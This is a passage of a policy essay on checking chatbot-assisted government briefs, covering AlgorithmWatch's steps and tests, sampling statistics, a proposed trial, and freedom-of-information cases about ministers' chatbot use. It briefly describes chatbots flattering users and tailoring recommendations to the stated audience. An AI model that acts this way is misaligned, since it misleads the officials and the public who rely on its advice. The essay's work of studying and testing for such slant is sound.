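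Complaints are still useful, because outsiders may know things that nobody in the ministry does. But a check can also be triggered without a complaint. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an agency must go through a new procedure if an update to an AI system effectively changes the rule it applies. A ministry could adapt this idea by repeating a standard set of policy questions whenever its supplier replaces the model.

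Caputo also hopes that AI will make patrols easier. Legislators' staff could search a record to find which alternatives an agency considered or which assumptions drove a cost estimate, so Congress could rely less on alarms. This would help staff find options that someone had recorded and rejected, but it wouldn't reliably reveal an option that nobody had thought of.

### How many briefs to sample

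Helming and Marsh include a patrol in their guidelines. In their example, a team in a fictional transport department reviews six briefs from one quarter. Helming and Marsh don't calculate how much six briefs can reveal, so the figures below illustrate this with assumed rates.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a ministry's briefs are skewed and the team picks six at random. Then

P(at least one skewed brief) = 1 − 0.9⁶ = about 47 per cent.

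The reviewers also have to recognise the problem. If they recognise only half of the skewed briefs they read, each brief has a 5 per cent chance of producing a find, and

P(at least one find) = 1 − 0.95⁶ = about 26 per cent.

| Briefs in the sample | Chance of a find if reviewers recognise every skewed brief | Chance of a find if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 26% |
| 22 | 90% | 68% |
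| 45 | 99% | 90% |

For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one skewed brief, the team needs to check 22 briefs if its reviewers recognise every skewed one, and 45 if they recognise half. Checking six briefs a quarter, or 24 a year, gives a yearly chance of 92 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second.

These figures assume that the team draws at random from a large number of briefs, and that each brief is skewed or sound independently of the others. They also assume that reviewers never mistake a sound brief for a skewed one and are equally likely to recognise each skewed one. The size of the pool matters little. If exactly four of 40 briefs are skewed, a sample of six has a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

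The assumption about reviewers matters more. Suppose half of the skewed briefs flatter the minister and half omit an option, and the reviewers catch all the flattery but none of the omissions. They still recognise half of the skewed briefs, so a sample of 45 still gives them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But even reading every brief would not help them find the omissions.

Finding no skew in six randomly chosen briefs is only weak evidence that briefs in general are sound. Even if 39 per cent of them were skewed, a random sample of six would include no skewed briefs about one time in 20.

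Small samples are better at revealing recurring patterns. If a pattern affects 60 per cent of briefs, a random sample of six will include at least two examples about 96 per cent of the time. In the fictional department, the team notices that most chatbot answers start with congestion pricing and that disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. The team can then add disability groups to its guidance.

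Sampling suits decisions that are numerous and similar, and Caputo suggests it for estimating error rates in mass rulings on individuals. A housing ministry that makes only three major decisions a year should check all three. Helming and Marsh's guidelines use sampling in addition to a colleague's check of every piece of work that passes the influence test.

### Before, during or after the work

The earliest useful check happens before anyone opens the chatbot. In Helming and Marsh's example, an official drafting a traffic brief first uses the department's own files to list the main stakeholders, their interests and the likely trade-offs. The official gives the list to a manager and later marks everything added after consulting the chatbot. The manager can then see how the framing changed and ask why.

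This takes little time and preserves a record of what the adviser thought before she read the chatbot's fluent answer, which she may not remember afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure how a chatbot changed people's choices partly because participants had first said which way they were leaning. But the list only shows that the framing changed, not whether it got worse, since the chatbot may have raised a good point. It also won't show an option that both the adviser and the chatbot missed, and it is of little use if she already asked a chatbot at home the night before.

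EU law gives some support to putting human judgement first. The Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it only compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft doesn't address, without suggesting answers. A system that drafts the judgment for the judge would not be exempt.

A reviewer who checks a brief just before sign-off can see all of it before the minister acts on it, but by then weeks of work may rest on the original framing. In the traffic example, the manager suspects that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist of options. A meeting with experts is two weeks away, so the manager plans to ask them for their own proposals first, without steering them towards the shortlist. If the minister had needed the brief that afternoon, the manager could have done little more than add a warning.

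The rent decision should therefore get its main check once the adviser has a list of options but before anyone starts drafting the bill. A shorter check before sign-off can focus on what has changed since then, such as the date from which new homes are exempt.

A check after the decision can't change the advice the minister received. But reviewers can compare many briefs, which is how the fictional team found that disability groups were missing, and they may be able to see what the policy did. This may be enough for a small grant scheme that the ministry can adjust next year, but not for the sale of 10,000 public flats, which the government may be unable to buy back.

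### Emergencies

Helming and Marsh want checks to remain part of the work "even under pressured circumstances". This is sensible because people are more likely to accept an answer without checking when they are in a hurry, and emergency measures can have large effects that outlast the emergency. But a check can take longer than the situation allows. If a flood has damaged 3,000 homes and the minister has until evening to decide whether to suspend evictions, a two-day review could leave families homeless.

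A better rule for emergencies is to do a short check first and complete it later. The adviser can spend five minutes listing options before she opens the chatbot. She can then save the conversation, and a colleague who hasn't seen it can say what is missing. The full check could follow within two weeks. If the order expires after a month unless the minister renews it, the full check can still affect whether it is renewed. Someone other than the adviser should decide what counts as an emergency, because she may otherwise treat every tight deadline as one.

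Simulations need more preparation. Luo and colleagues say, for example, that simulating the crowd at a large event could reveal weaknesses in an evacuation plan before a crisis. A ministry has time to involve residents and arrange independent validation months before a flood, but not on the day. If it hasn't done this beforehand, the minister's order should not rely significantly on an untested simulation of how displaced tenants will behave.

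## What should a check consist of?

Once a ministry has picked the briefs that need a check, somebody has to do more with each one than reread it. The most detailed proposal comes from the guidelines that Helming and Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026. They rest on three principles. Users should treat every chatbot answer as a first draft full of choices they did not make, and they should be able to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. The organisation should also treat learning to use AI as a shared task, in which people record and discuss their experiences. Seven steps put this into practice:

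1. Decide whether the chatbot's output could influence the decision.
2. Name an owner, who does the work and answers for it, and a second person to check it.
3. Make sure both of them know the typical risks, such as flattery.
4. The owner challenges the chatbot's answers and looks beyond them, by changing the prompts and by using experts, databases and other sources.
5. The owner keeps a short record of this.
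6. The checker examines the output and the record, and sends the work back if they show no real challenge.
7. From time to time, the whole team reviews a sample of outputs and records.

The decision record in step 5 has no fixed format, but it must answer three questions. For the rent decision, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What did the chatbot contribute, and where did it influence the work? | It suggested four options and drafted the paragraph on construction. |
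| What did we accept, and what did we treat with scepticism? | We accepted the exemption for new buildings. We left out its estimate of lost construction until our analysts had checked it. |
| Did we consider other framings or options, and how? | We asked again with tenants' security as the goal. A housing economist suggested a cap that expires after three years, and we added it. |

In the German edition, *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots* by Loi, Marsh and Helming (2026), how thoroughly the owner checks an output depends on its quality and on the importance of the decision. Minor briefs can therefore go through the steps faster, which partly makes up for the yes-or-no scope test.

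### A brief on traffic

Helming and Marsh illustrate the steps with an invented dialogue in a transport department. Alex has to draft a brief for a minister who wants less peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years and is open to proposals. The topic is fairly new to Alex, who wants to use a chatbot to find the key issues quickly. Alex becomes the owner, and Alex's manager, Morgan, is the checker.

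Alex first sends Morgan a list of stakeholders, interests and trade-offs, then asks the chatbot for the best approach. The chatbot recommends charging drivers, because this cuts peak-hour traffic by 15 to 25 per cent. When Alex asks what would reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport instead.

Alex and a colleague, Sam, add each group on the list to the prompt in turn. Each time, they ask for several ranked solutions with sources and put the results in a table. They also ask the chatbot which groups they have missed, and mark every addition to the list.

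Alex shortlists the few options that keep coming up, then realises that all their prompts have asked for arguments in favour of something. So they ask the chatbot to criticise the shortlist from the perspective of small business owners, and then of commuters. If this produces a new argument, they have to change the shortlist or explain why the argument doesn't change their choice.

The recommendation depends heavily on certain claims, such as the 15 to 25 per cent figure, and Alex lists these for the department's analysts. Because the list is long, Alex and Sam plan to do a first check themselves. They will ask several chatbots to assess the claims, once with the sources attached and once without them, in separate chats.

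Morgan likes the range of prompts but worries about the chatbot's influence on the shortlist, so Morgan plans to ask experts for their own proposals before raising the key claims. Alex suspects these claims may be accurate but measure the wrong things. Morgan also sees from the list of sources that most of the evidence is international, so Alex will repeat the prompts with data on the country's own cities and may upload the department's polling.

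In the team review, the staff find that chatbots are quick to call an approach the "consensus". They add a warning about this to their guidance, along with a list of stakeholders to ask about. They also keep Alex's before-and-after comparison as a model for others.

The strongest safeguards in this story are the list, the analysts and the experts. None of them depends on clever prompting, and they would also improve a brief prepared without AI. The changed prompts do less than they appear to, because they vary whose interests count but keep congestion as the problem, leaving out whether, say, polluted air or poor access to jobs matters more. The story is also a best case, since everyone in it is conscientious and the experts happen to be available.

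### Three tests and what they miss

The audience swap, one of three tests for slant that Helming and Marsh recommend, is meant to detect sycophancy. The user asks the same question twice, changing only the reader or the reader's stated concern, and checks whether the recommendation changes. For example, the user could ask which approach the evidence supports best, once for a minister who worries about drivers and once for a minister who worries about cyclists. The emphasis may reasonably change, but the assessment of the evidence should not. Alex's question about low-income commuters is not a clean example, because it asks for something different and should get a different answer.

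The guidelines don't mention repeating the test, but a single comparison says very little. Suppose a chatbot recommends road charges in 70 per cent of its answers and public transport in the rest, whoever the reader is. If Alex asks once for each minister, the chance of getting two different recommendations is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent,

even though the reader made no difference. Now suppose the reader matters a lot, so that the chatbot recommends road charges 70 per cent of the time for one minister and 30 per cent for the other. The chance of different recommendations is then

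0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent.

Alex can hardly distinguish these cases from one pair of answers. If Alex asks 20 times for each minister and treats a gap of six or more recommendations as a warning, the test gives a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time and detects the strong effect about 80 per cent of the time. Few officials will read 40 answers, but software can send the prompts and count the recommendations. AlgorithmWatch similarly automated its tests.

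Even a well-run audience swap misses any flaw that both versions share. If the chatbot never mentions disabled passengers to either minister, the answers will match and the brief will pass.

In the source-label swap, the user gives the chatbot the same argument under different names, and once with no name. As in Loi's second study, she should keep the text identical and start a new conversation for each version. She should also reread the argument without the name and decide what evidence would persuade her.

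A change in the rating doesn't show which rating is right, because a reliable source can be a good reason to trust a figure such as the 15 to 25 per cent. The swap also can't reveal an argument the chatbot left out earlier. A chatbot with web search might also identify the author of an unnamed text.

In the third test, colleagues compare their prompts and answers to detect convergence. If several people get the same headings and the same "obvious" recommendation, Helming and Marsh advise them to treat the similarity as shared influence instead of consensus. They should look for assumptions their prompts share and try other settings, such as the temperature, which controls how far a model's wording can depart from the most probable. But the answers may also agree because the evidence is clear or because every version of the model has the same gap, and colleagues can only find out which by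 checking a source outside the chatbot.

An experiment on street space comes closest to testing whether it matters who writes the prompt. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, collected 443 prompts from people in a large North American city, including members of disability, immigrant and seniors' groups, and added paraphrases and new scenarios. One model then judged 50 short cases. With a single author's prompt, it chose a compromise in 24 per cent of cases and split the rest evenly between favouring cars and favouring walking, cycling and transit. With prompts from the shared collection, it chose a compromise in 48 to 52 per cent of cases.

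Twelve people from six groups rated how acceptable the answers were for their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 for a curated collection, and 5.48 when representative organisations could also block prompts they considered harmful.

Mushkani calls the pilot an illustration, and it should be treated only as that. It used one model and few raters, and a different single author might have written a prompt that produced more compromises. An acceptable compromise can also be a bad policy, such as a bus lane too short to speed up any bus. Still, a ministry could easily adopt one rule from the checklist for shared prompts, which requires at least one counter-prompt alongside any prompt used for deliberation. If the housing team shares a template for listing the benefits of a rent cap, it should also share one for listing the harms.

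### How two other guides differ

The CRAFT principles from Stellenbosch University are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Like the AlgorithmWatch guidelines, they call for a named person who answers for the work, checks against original sources, and a search for perspectives the model has left out. But Fourie and colleagues go further in two ways.

One is disclosure. The AlgorithmWatch record is mainly for the checker and the team, whereas Fourie and colleagues want policymakers to state where and how they used an LLM, with more detail the more it contributed to substance rather than language. They argue that a policy's legitimacy depends on people being able to understand how policymakers drafted it. They don't consider undisclosed use plagiarism, because an LLM is not an author whose work someone could steal. In their own paper, they disclose that they used an LLM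 to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise parts of the document and to write the first draft of the summary table.

Under this rule, the housing adviser could briefly mention that the chatbot corrected grammar, but she would have to say so if the exemption for new buildings came from it. She can do this accurately only if she kept a record, so disclosure needs something like step 5. Disclosing that a chatbot chose the options does not improve them, and Fourie and colleagues warn that disclosure supports legitimacy only if policymakers have already applied the other four principles.

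The other difference is that Fourie and colleagues include the ability to work without AI under control. The AlgorithmWatch steps give staff some practice at this, for example when they list stakeholders from their own files. But a team could follow all seven steps for years without writing a full brief unaided. Fourie and colleagues don't say how to maintain this ability. A ministry could have its advisers write one brief in ten without a chatbot, which would also let reviewers compare AI-assisted briefs with unaided ones.

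The third proposal is the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service* (2025), a guide for British officials by the Cambridge researcher Aleksei Turobov. It sorts uses into four levels, from foundational tasks to critical decisions, each with its own safeguards, according to the institute's *Balancing innovation and accountability* (2025). The guide also divides uses into prohibited, restricted and controlled tiers to protect sensitive data, and recommends a central team to share expertise between departments.

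Graded levels match effort to stakes better than AlgorithmWatch's single threshold, but deciding which level a task belongs to is difficult. Government Transformation's *New guide published to help Civil Servants use AI responsibly* gives summarising documents as an example of a low-risk task and policy formulation as a higher-risk one. But a summary of 4,000 consultation responses can shape a policy more than anything the adviser writes afterwards.

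The Bennett Institute for Public Policy and AlgorithmWatch also differ in emphasis on prompts. The Bennett Institute promotes prompting techniques to get "consistent, reliable results", and its guide includes templates for ministerial briefings. Consistency is useful when 20 officials extract figures from reports, but if they use the same template to look for options, it can produce the convergence that AlgorithmWatch warns about. The two organisations only partly disagree, since AlgorithmWatch cites with approval the guide's advice that officials try several prompts. Helming and Marsh think an organisation can't prescribe one right way to write prompts but can require named people, specific tests and minimal records.

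### What the checks cost

Sturdy and Dobson, in *Generative AI rollout in government*, cite a government study in which the potential time savings from AI came to nearly two working weeks per person a year. That is roughly 70 hours. If a full check takes the owner and the checker three hours between them, then

70 hours / 3 hours per brief = about 23 briefs,

so an adviser who writes two such briefs a month would use up the whole saving. At half an hour per brief, the same 23 checks would take less than 12 hours. The savings cover all kinds of office work, and nobody knows how much of them comes from writing briefs, so the real balance could be better or worse.

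AlgorithmWatch expects politicians and officials to object that safeguards add work to an already bureaucratic job, and replies that some friction is an integral part of democracy. This is true but too general to justify any particular safeguard. A delay is worthwhile if it stops a minister from acting on a slanted brief, but keeping records that nobody reads only adds work. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, and concludes that it depends on whether people use the records.

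A team with little time should therefore start with the quickest parts. Writing down stakeholders and options before opening the chatbot takes about ten minutes. Sturdy and Dobson, both former senior civil servants, similarly advise officials to know when to think first and use AI second. Asking which single claim, if wrong, would change the recommendation takes even less time and shows the analysts where to begin.

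### Can the checker rely on the record?

The person under review writes the record. She may forget which ideas were hers, leave out the prompt in which she asked for arguments supporting the minister's view, or describe a careless test as thorough. She could also ask the chatbot to write the record.

Helming and Marsh reduce this problem by having the checker also look at the chatbot's outputs. To prevent rubber-stamping, they suggest nobody should clear a brief without a minimal trace of the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes. The trace would be more reliable if the system saved it automatically. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans something similar for a trial in which LLMs evaluate procurement applications. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), it will use change controls for its models, prompts and data sets to document how it evaluated the applications.

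People working on policy need to try out bad ideas, and a complete log can discourage this. If the adviser knows that her manager will read every half-formed question, she may put the awkward ones to a chatbot on her own phone. A reasonable compromise is for the system to keep the full log for a limited time, while the checker reads the short record and opens the log only to check a few randomly chosen claims. This would catch a false record fairly often without monitoring everything the adviser asks, but it would still miss any questions she asked on her phone.

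An honest record doesn't help much if the checker doesn't know the subject. According to Helming and Marsh, the warning signs are that the checker accepts an argument because it sounds convincing and can't say what would decisively show it was wrong. They advise teams to send the work to a subject expert where possible, and otherwise to state how they verified the claims behind the recommendation. But stating how claims were verified doesn't help a manager who has never worked on housing notice what the brief leaves out.

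Experts are scarce and may have interests of their own. For example, the economist who knows most about the city's rents may work for the landlords' association. Morgan's approach of asking several experts for proposals before showing them the shortlist helps with both problems, because each expert can raise what the others left out. A small team may realistically manage only a 20-minute call to one landlord and one tenants' adviser.

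### Politicians who have no manager

The AlgorithmWatch steps fit a ministry where Alex reports to Morgan better than they fit a politician. AlgorithmWatch reports that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said he often uses a chatbot for one or two hours a day. He gives it unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result and then starts again, usually for four or five rounds. After that many rounds, anyone would find it difficult to mark which ideas came from the chatbot.

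It is also unclear who would check a minister's decisions. Helming and Marsh allow the checker to be a more senior colleague or a specialist in AI accountability. But a minister has no superior inside the ministry, and a specialist who works for him may hesitate to send his ideas back. The prime minister's office could check major decisions, but it has its own political reasons to approve or block a proposal.

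A minister can do part of the check alone by writing down her view before she first prompts the AI. She can then ask an official who hasn't seen the chat to make the best case against her conclusion. Backbench members of parliament often have only one or two staff, so a parliamentary research service that works for all parties would be a better checker for them. A parliament could offer this service but would struggle to make it compulsory, because members would be reluctant to show anyone the prompts in which they tested arguments against their own party.

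### A trial of the checks

Neither Helming and Marsh nor Fourie and colleagues report a trial of their proposals. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy calls its guide "tried and tested", but the guide's description mentions conversations with civil servants and gives no measured results. Loi and colleagues are asking politicians and officials for feedback so they can adapt their guidelines to practice. This feedback will show whether people find the steps workable, but the steps' effect on political decisions remains unmeasured.

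Researchers could measure it with 240 pairs of officials, each consisting of an owner and a checker. Every pair would write two briefs on fictional policy problems with the help of a chatbot. For one brief, the researchers would secretly instruct the chatbot to leave out a good option, and for the other they would leave it alone. They would assign the pairs at random to three groups of 80:

- One group reviews its briefs in the usual way.
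- One group follows the AlgorithmWatch steps.
- One group gets as much extra time as the steps require, but no instructions on how to use it.

Specialists who don't know which group a brief came from would judge whether it includes the missing option. If usual review restores the option in 20 per cent of briefs and the steps restore it in 40 per cent, groups of this size have about an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The group with extra time is needed because any improvement might come from working longer rather than from the steps. The briefs from the unaltered chatbot would show whether the checks also lead people to reject sound advice.

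The researchers could test whether the checks change decisions as well as briefs by randomly assigning the finished briefs to local councillors and asking them to choose a policy. They should also repeat the trial with the same officials after six months, because by then some owners may be copying last month's record and some checkers may have stopped reading it.

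## How can the public find out that AI was used?

Most of what outsiders know about politicians' use of AI comes from records requests, official registers, parliamentary questions and the politicians themselves. One case became public because a passenger on a train took photographs.

### Seven questions to ChatGPT

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 someone asked his department, DSIT, for his whole chat history under the Freedom of Information Act. The department refused. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the file mixed personal chats with official ones, and the Act covers only information that relates to the department's work. Officials estimated that separating the two would take more than 24 hours, or £600 of staff time, the limit above which a department can refuse.

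The department also suggested narrower wording that it could answer, requesting a plain text copy of what Kyle had asked ChatGPT in his official capacity and what it had replied. The department received a request in those words the same day, and DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the request succeeded a month later.

The magazine *New Scientist* thus obtained a list of seven questions Kyle had asked a chatbot, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "digital inclusion" meant and which podcasts he should appear on. According to The Independent, the podcast prompt began "I'm secretary of state for science, innovation and technology in the United Kingdom." This is rare evidence of a minister telling a chatbot who he is, which can change the answer. The question about small businesses could have informed policy, but the list doesn't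 show what he did with the reply. Outsiders also can't check how the department decided which chats were official.

Later requests were less successful. When one person asked for the prompts of four other ministers in the department, DSIT (2025) replied that it held the information but refused the request as "vexatious", which in British law can simply mean that answering would be too much work. On the same day, DSIT (2025) told someone else that no minister except Kyle had used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

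Both replies could be true if the four ministers used a different chatbot, since only the first request covered other AI systems. But a mix-up seems more likely, because the refusal discusses a search for material on Kyle's chat history and an email's subject line, neither of which the requester had mentioned. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that the four ministers used AI at all.

The department refused a third request, about all British ministers, because of the cost. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) advised the requester to name a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. That is a reasonable way to reduce the work, but requesters often ask because they don't know which minister used which chatbot, or when.

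### Official or personal use?

In Germany, AlgorithmWatch copied the *New Scientist* approach and asked for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry answered that Karsten Wildberger had not used AI chatbots as minister, but he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he used them, especially Claude, often for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellery had not replied to the January request when AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* appeared.

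Wildberger and his ministry could both be telling the truth if the ministry counts only chatbots that it provides, or treats a minister's thinking as private. AlgorithmWatch objects that a digital minister's thoughts shape what his ministry does, so it is hard to see how this use could fall outside his role. The objection is strong if he was thinking about digital policy, but *Die Zeit* doesn't report which thoughts he dictated, and only the chats could show whether he was.

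The British department went by subject in Kyle's case and released what related to his role. Subject is a better test than who owns the account, because a chatbot's framing of the housing problem has the same effect on a rent law whichever account the minister used. It is harder to apply, though, because a minister who asks on a Sunday evening why rents are rising, and remembers the answer in a meeting on Monday, may honestly think of the chat as private.

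The British reply of 2026 said that neither Liz Kendall nor Kanishka Narayan had used a chatbot for ministerial business. It leaves the same gap because it doesn't cover personal use. According to Tech.eu, Kendall told the BBC, "I use AI personally rather than at work." The reply also doesn't cover the advisers who write the ministers' briefs.

Searches of devices leave other gaps. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025) reports no logged visits to ChatGPT by ministers from government devices. The request covered about 15 months, from the start of 2024, but the government keeps these logs for only six months. The logs would also miss any use of ChatGPT on a minister's own phone. The evidence is even weaker for special advisers, who are political appointees. The Scottish Government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* says there are no transcripts because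 the advisers "have confirmed they do not use AI for Government business".

Rules against unapproved AI tools give people another reason to describe their use as personal. In the Home Office's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones said that ministers, advisers and officials may use only AI tools that their department has approved. This includes consumer chatbots used for official business. The rule makes sense for security, but a minister who admits to drafting a policy on her own ChatGPT account now also admits breaking it.

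A request could instead start from a piece of advice and ask for the AI chats used to prepare it. Someone in New Zealand asked for the Copilot and ChatGPT transcripts of every official who had helped advise a minister on AI during one week in May 2026. The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding artificial intelligence advice transcripts to the Minister* (2026) shows that the request failed because the commission had given no such advice that week. Still, this wording avoids the problem of the minister's capacity and covers the staff who write the briefs.

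### Do officials have to keep their prompts?

Even a precise request can find only records that someone has kept. In Britain, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the information regulator (the ICO), confirms that prompts and answers are subject to the Freedom of Information Act if staff used AI for work. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search it. Staff should also move official information from the tool to the organisation's own records system. Redbox kept chats for only 30 days, so a request for the chats behind a two-month-old brief would have found nothing unless staff had moved them.

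American states have gone into more detail. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats a chat as a public record if it relates to public business, even if the official used a personal account. But MRSC, a non-profit that advises the state's local governments, thinks officials most likely don't have to retain prompts by themselves. It compares them to a browsing history, which an official may delete once the agency no longer needs it. An official may therefore be able to lawfully delete a chat that is a public record before anyone requests it.

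In North Carolina, an official "makes" a record when she types a work prompt and "receives" one when the answer arrives, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. The federal government reads similar words much more narrowly. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. An agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that is only stored on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers.

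A chat is more likely to count as a record if officials relied on it for a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system, and less likely if an employee kept it only for her own convenience.

Suppose a federal housing adviser asks a chatbot for options, retypes four of them into a brief and never saves the chat. Her reliance on the answer counts in favour of keeping it, but the agency never kept a copy. Even if she had saved the chat, it might be an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, and agencies may destroy those once the later record exists. There would then be a record of the brief but not of the question that produced its options. The rule could affect many chats, since FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's count of over 3.4 million government AI users in May.

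The broad state rules have produced the best evidence of how officials use chatbots. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the Washington broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the uses as mundane, such as fixing code or summarising meeting notes. But Sanford's Online Journalism Awards entry, which has the same title, also lists policy documents, talking points and updates to cities' long-term plans. RANGE Media, which also ran the story, shows that the mayor of Bellingham sent a letter partly written by ChatGPT to support a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe.

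Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* reports that the logs also led Bellingham to investigate an employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one company for a city contract. The records obtained by Cascade PBS and KNKX contain no sign that the employee had a financial motive. A register of AI tools could not have revealed any of this, because the evidence was in the wording of the prompts.

Sanford's stories focused on Bellingham and Everett because they answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle was still sending its logs in instalments. Because they were more open, the two cities received more scrutiny than others that may have used AI just as much.

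### Registers and parliamentary questions

Registers let people learn which AI tools exist, who supplies them and what they are for, without having to ask the right question. Britain publishes algorithmic transparency records, Germany has a "marketplace of AI opportunities", and Switzerland's Competence Network for AI keeps a project database. *How is AI being used in UK government?*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government has made the British records compulsory for its departments. It also quotes Kyle's admission that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms.

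However, a register entry describes a tool, and a general chatbot has thousands of uses. The Redbox record, for example, does not show which policies Redbox helped to develop. Registers also cover tools that a government builds or buys, so they would not normally include the account that a minister opened for himself. Even a government's own project, such as Switzerland's GovGPT, can be missing from official websites.

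Members of parliament can ask more specific questions. In Germany, the left-wing party Die Linke has repeatedly used formal written questions to ask how the federal government uses AI. In October 2025 the government mostly referred it to the marketplace and to guidelines that were already public. According to evidence given to a UK parliamentary committee, British written questions have a slightly higher cost limit than freedom of information requests, and the answers can include new analysis, not just existing documents. Departments still often refuse them in the same words they use to refuse freedom of information requests. An answer is also limited by the question. The Home Office answer described the rules and not what anyone had done, because the question was whether people were allowed to use certain chatbots.

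### A photograph and some telltale phrases

In November 2026 a passenger on a train from London photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, working on a speech with ChatGPT. LBC's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* reports that the aide had asked for feedback on a draft and the chatbot suggested how to make it "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that someone had already written the draft and that Burnham writes most of his own speeches. The final version did not include the suggestions, according to a news agency report in The Straits Times, *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*.

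The photographs prove that the aide used ChatGPT, but they don't show how this affected the speech. The chatbot had praised a passage about miners, their families and the wider community, and Burnham did speak about mines, working men's clubs and choirs. But that theme was already in the draft, so its presence in the speech doesn't show that ChatGPT influenced it. To find out whether the speech used any of the chatbot's advice, someone would have to compare the draft, the chat and the speech.

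Researchers can also look for signs of AI use in politicians' speeches by counting phrases typical of chatbots. This works better for a whole parliament than for one speech, because any MP may happen to like one of those phrases.

The result depends heavily on the error rates. If a method flags a share q of all speeches, wrongly flags a share f of the human ones and catches a share s of the AI-assisted ones, then

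true share of AI-assisted speeches = (q − f) / (s − f).

The study of the British Parliament described earlier flagged 243 of 4,200 speeches, or 5.8 per cent. Suppose its method catches 80 per cent of AI-assisted speeches. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other speeches, about 6 per cent of all speeches would be AI-assisted. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent, only about 1 per cent would be AI-assisted, and more than 200 of the 243 flagged speeches would be false alarms.

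Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate by running the method on speeches from before ChatGPT existed. The rate may have risen since then, because people who read a lot of AI-written text may start to use its phrases. Even with Pangram, whose makers claim a far lower rate, a flag is enough reason to ask an MP whether she used AI, but not to accuse her of it.

### The case against publishing everything

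Publishing every work-related government chat would make most of this investigation unnecessary, but it would discourage advisers from trying out bad ideas even more than letting managers read their logs would. If the housing adviser asked for the best arguments for abolishing rent control, for example, a newspaper could print the prompt as if it were a plan.

In *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, reposted on johansen.se, Tom Felle asks whether a politician's draft ideas in a chatbot are private thought or a public record. The American archives' exemption for rough notes that nobody else sees suggests they are private, but the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a notebook, also generates options. There is a good case for keeping the adviser's half-formed question private, but a much weaker one for the part of the answer that ended up in the brief.

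Prompts can also reveal what a government is planning. If landlords learned that a ministry was considering a rent cap from January, they could raise rents in December. This risk justifies keeping the chats secret until the minister announces the cap, but usually not for ten years afterwards.

The third objection is that officials will move to private accounts. Seattle's employees are not authorised to use ChatGPT, yet OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (2026) reports that chat logs show some of them experimenting with it. Washington and Indiana treat work done on a personal account as a public record, so switching has no legal advantage there, but an agency can't easily search an account it doesn't know about. Full disclosure might therefore give the public only the harmless chats.

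A short public statement describing what AI contributed to a decision would avoid much of this harm. The ministry could base it on the internal decision record and keep the chats with the AI for a fixed period, so that an information commissioner could inspect them in confidence. The statement would still rely on the adviser's honesty.

### Does admitting it cost trust?

Ministers who disclose that they used AI may be judged more harshly for it. The experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence of this, because none tested how people react when a minister admits that AI helped with a decision. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated badly reasoned comments more highly when they were labelled "human". In the one by Wuttke and colleagues, trust depended on whether people also read about AI's risks. The content of a disclosure may therefore matter as much as the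 fact that AI was used. Breisinger's plan would test disclosure on policymakers, but not on voters.

The denials that *The Economist* got from British MPs suggest that politicians expect a penalty for using AI. Narayan has urged MPs to stop using ChatGPT to write their speeches. After the photographs from the train, Lee Anderson, chairman of the rival party Reform UK, called the prime minister "AI Andy", although the aide had only asked for feedback on a draft.

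A politician who cares only about her reputation will disclose her use of AI if

cost of admitting it < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

As a made-up example, suppose a politician would lose 5 points of approval by admitting she used AI, and 15 if she hid it and was found out. She gains from honesty only if the chance of being found out is above one in three. Her chance of being found out through the routes described here is probably much lower, especially if she chatted with an AI on a private phone and it influenced only the list of options she considered.

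Random inspections of the AI chats used to prepare important briefs would make AI use more likely to be discovered. A rule that every brief must state how AI was used, even if the answer is "not at all", would probably make admitting it less damaging, because a minister who complied would no longer stand out. The wording of the statement also matters, because Pickering and colleagues found that people object less to AI that assists politicians than to AI that decides for them. A label such as "produced with AI" leaves readers to guess which one happened.

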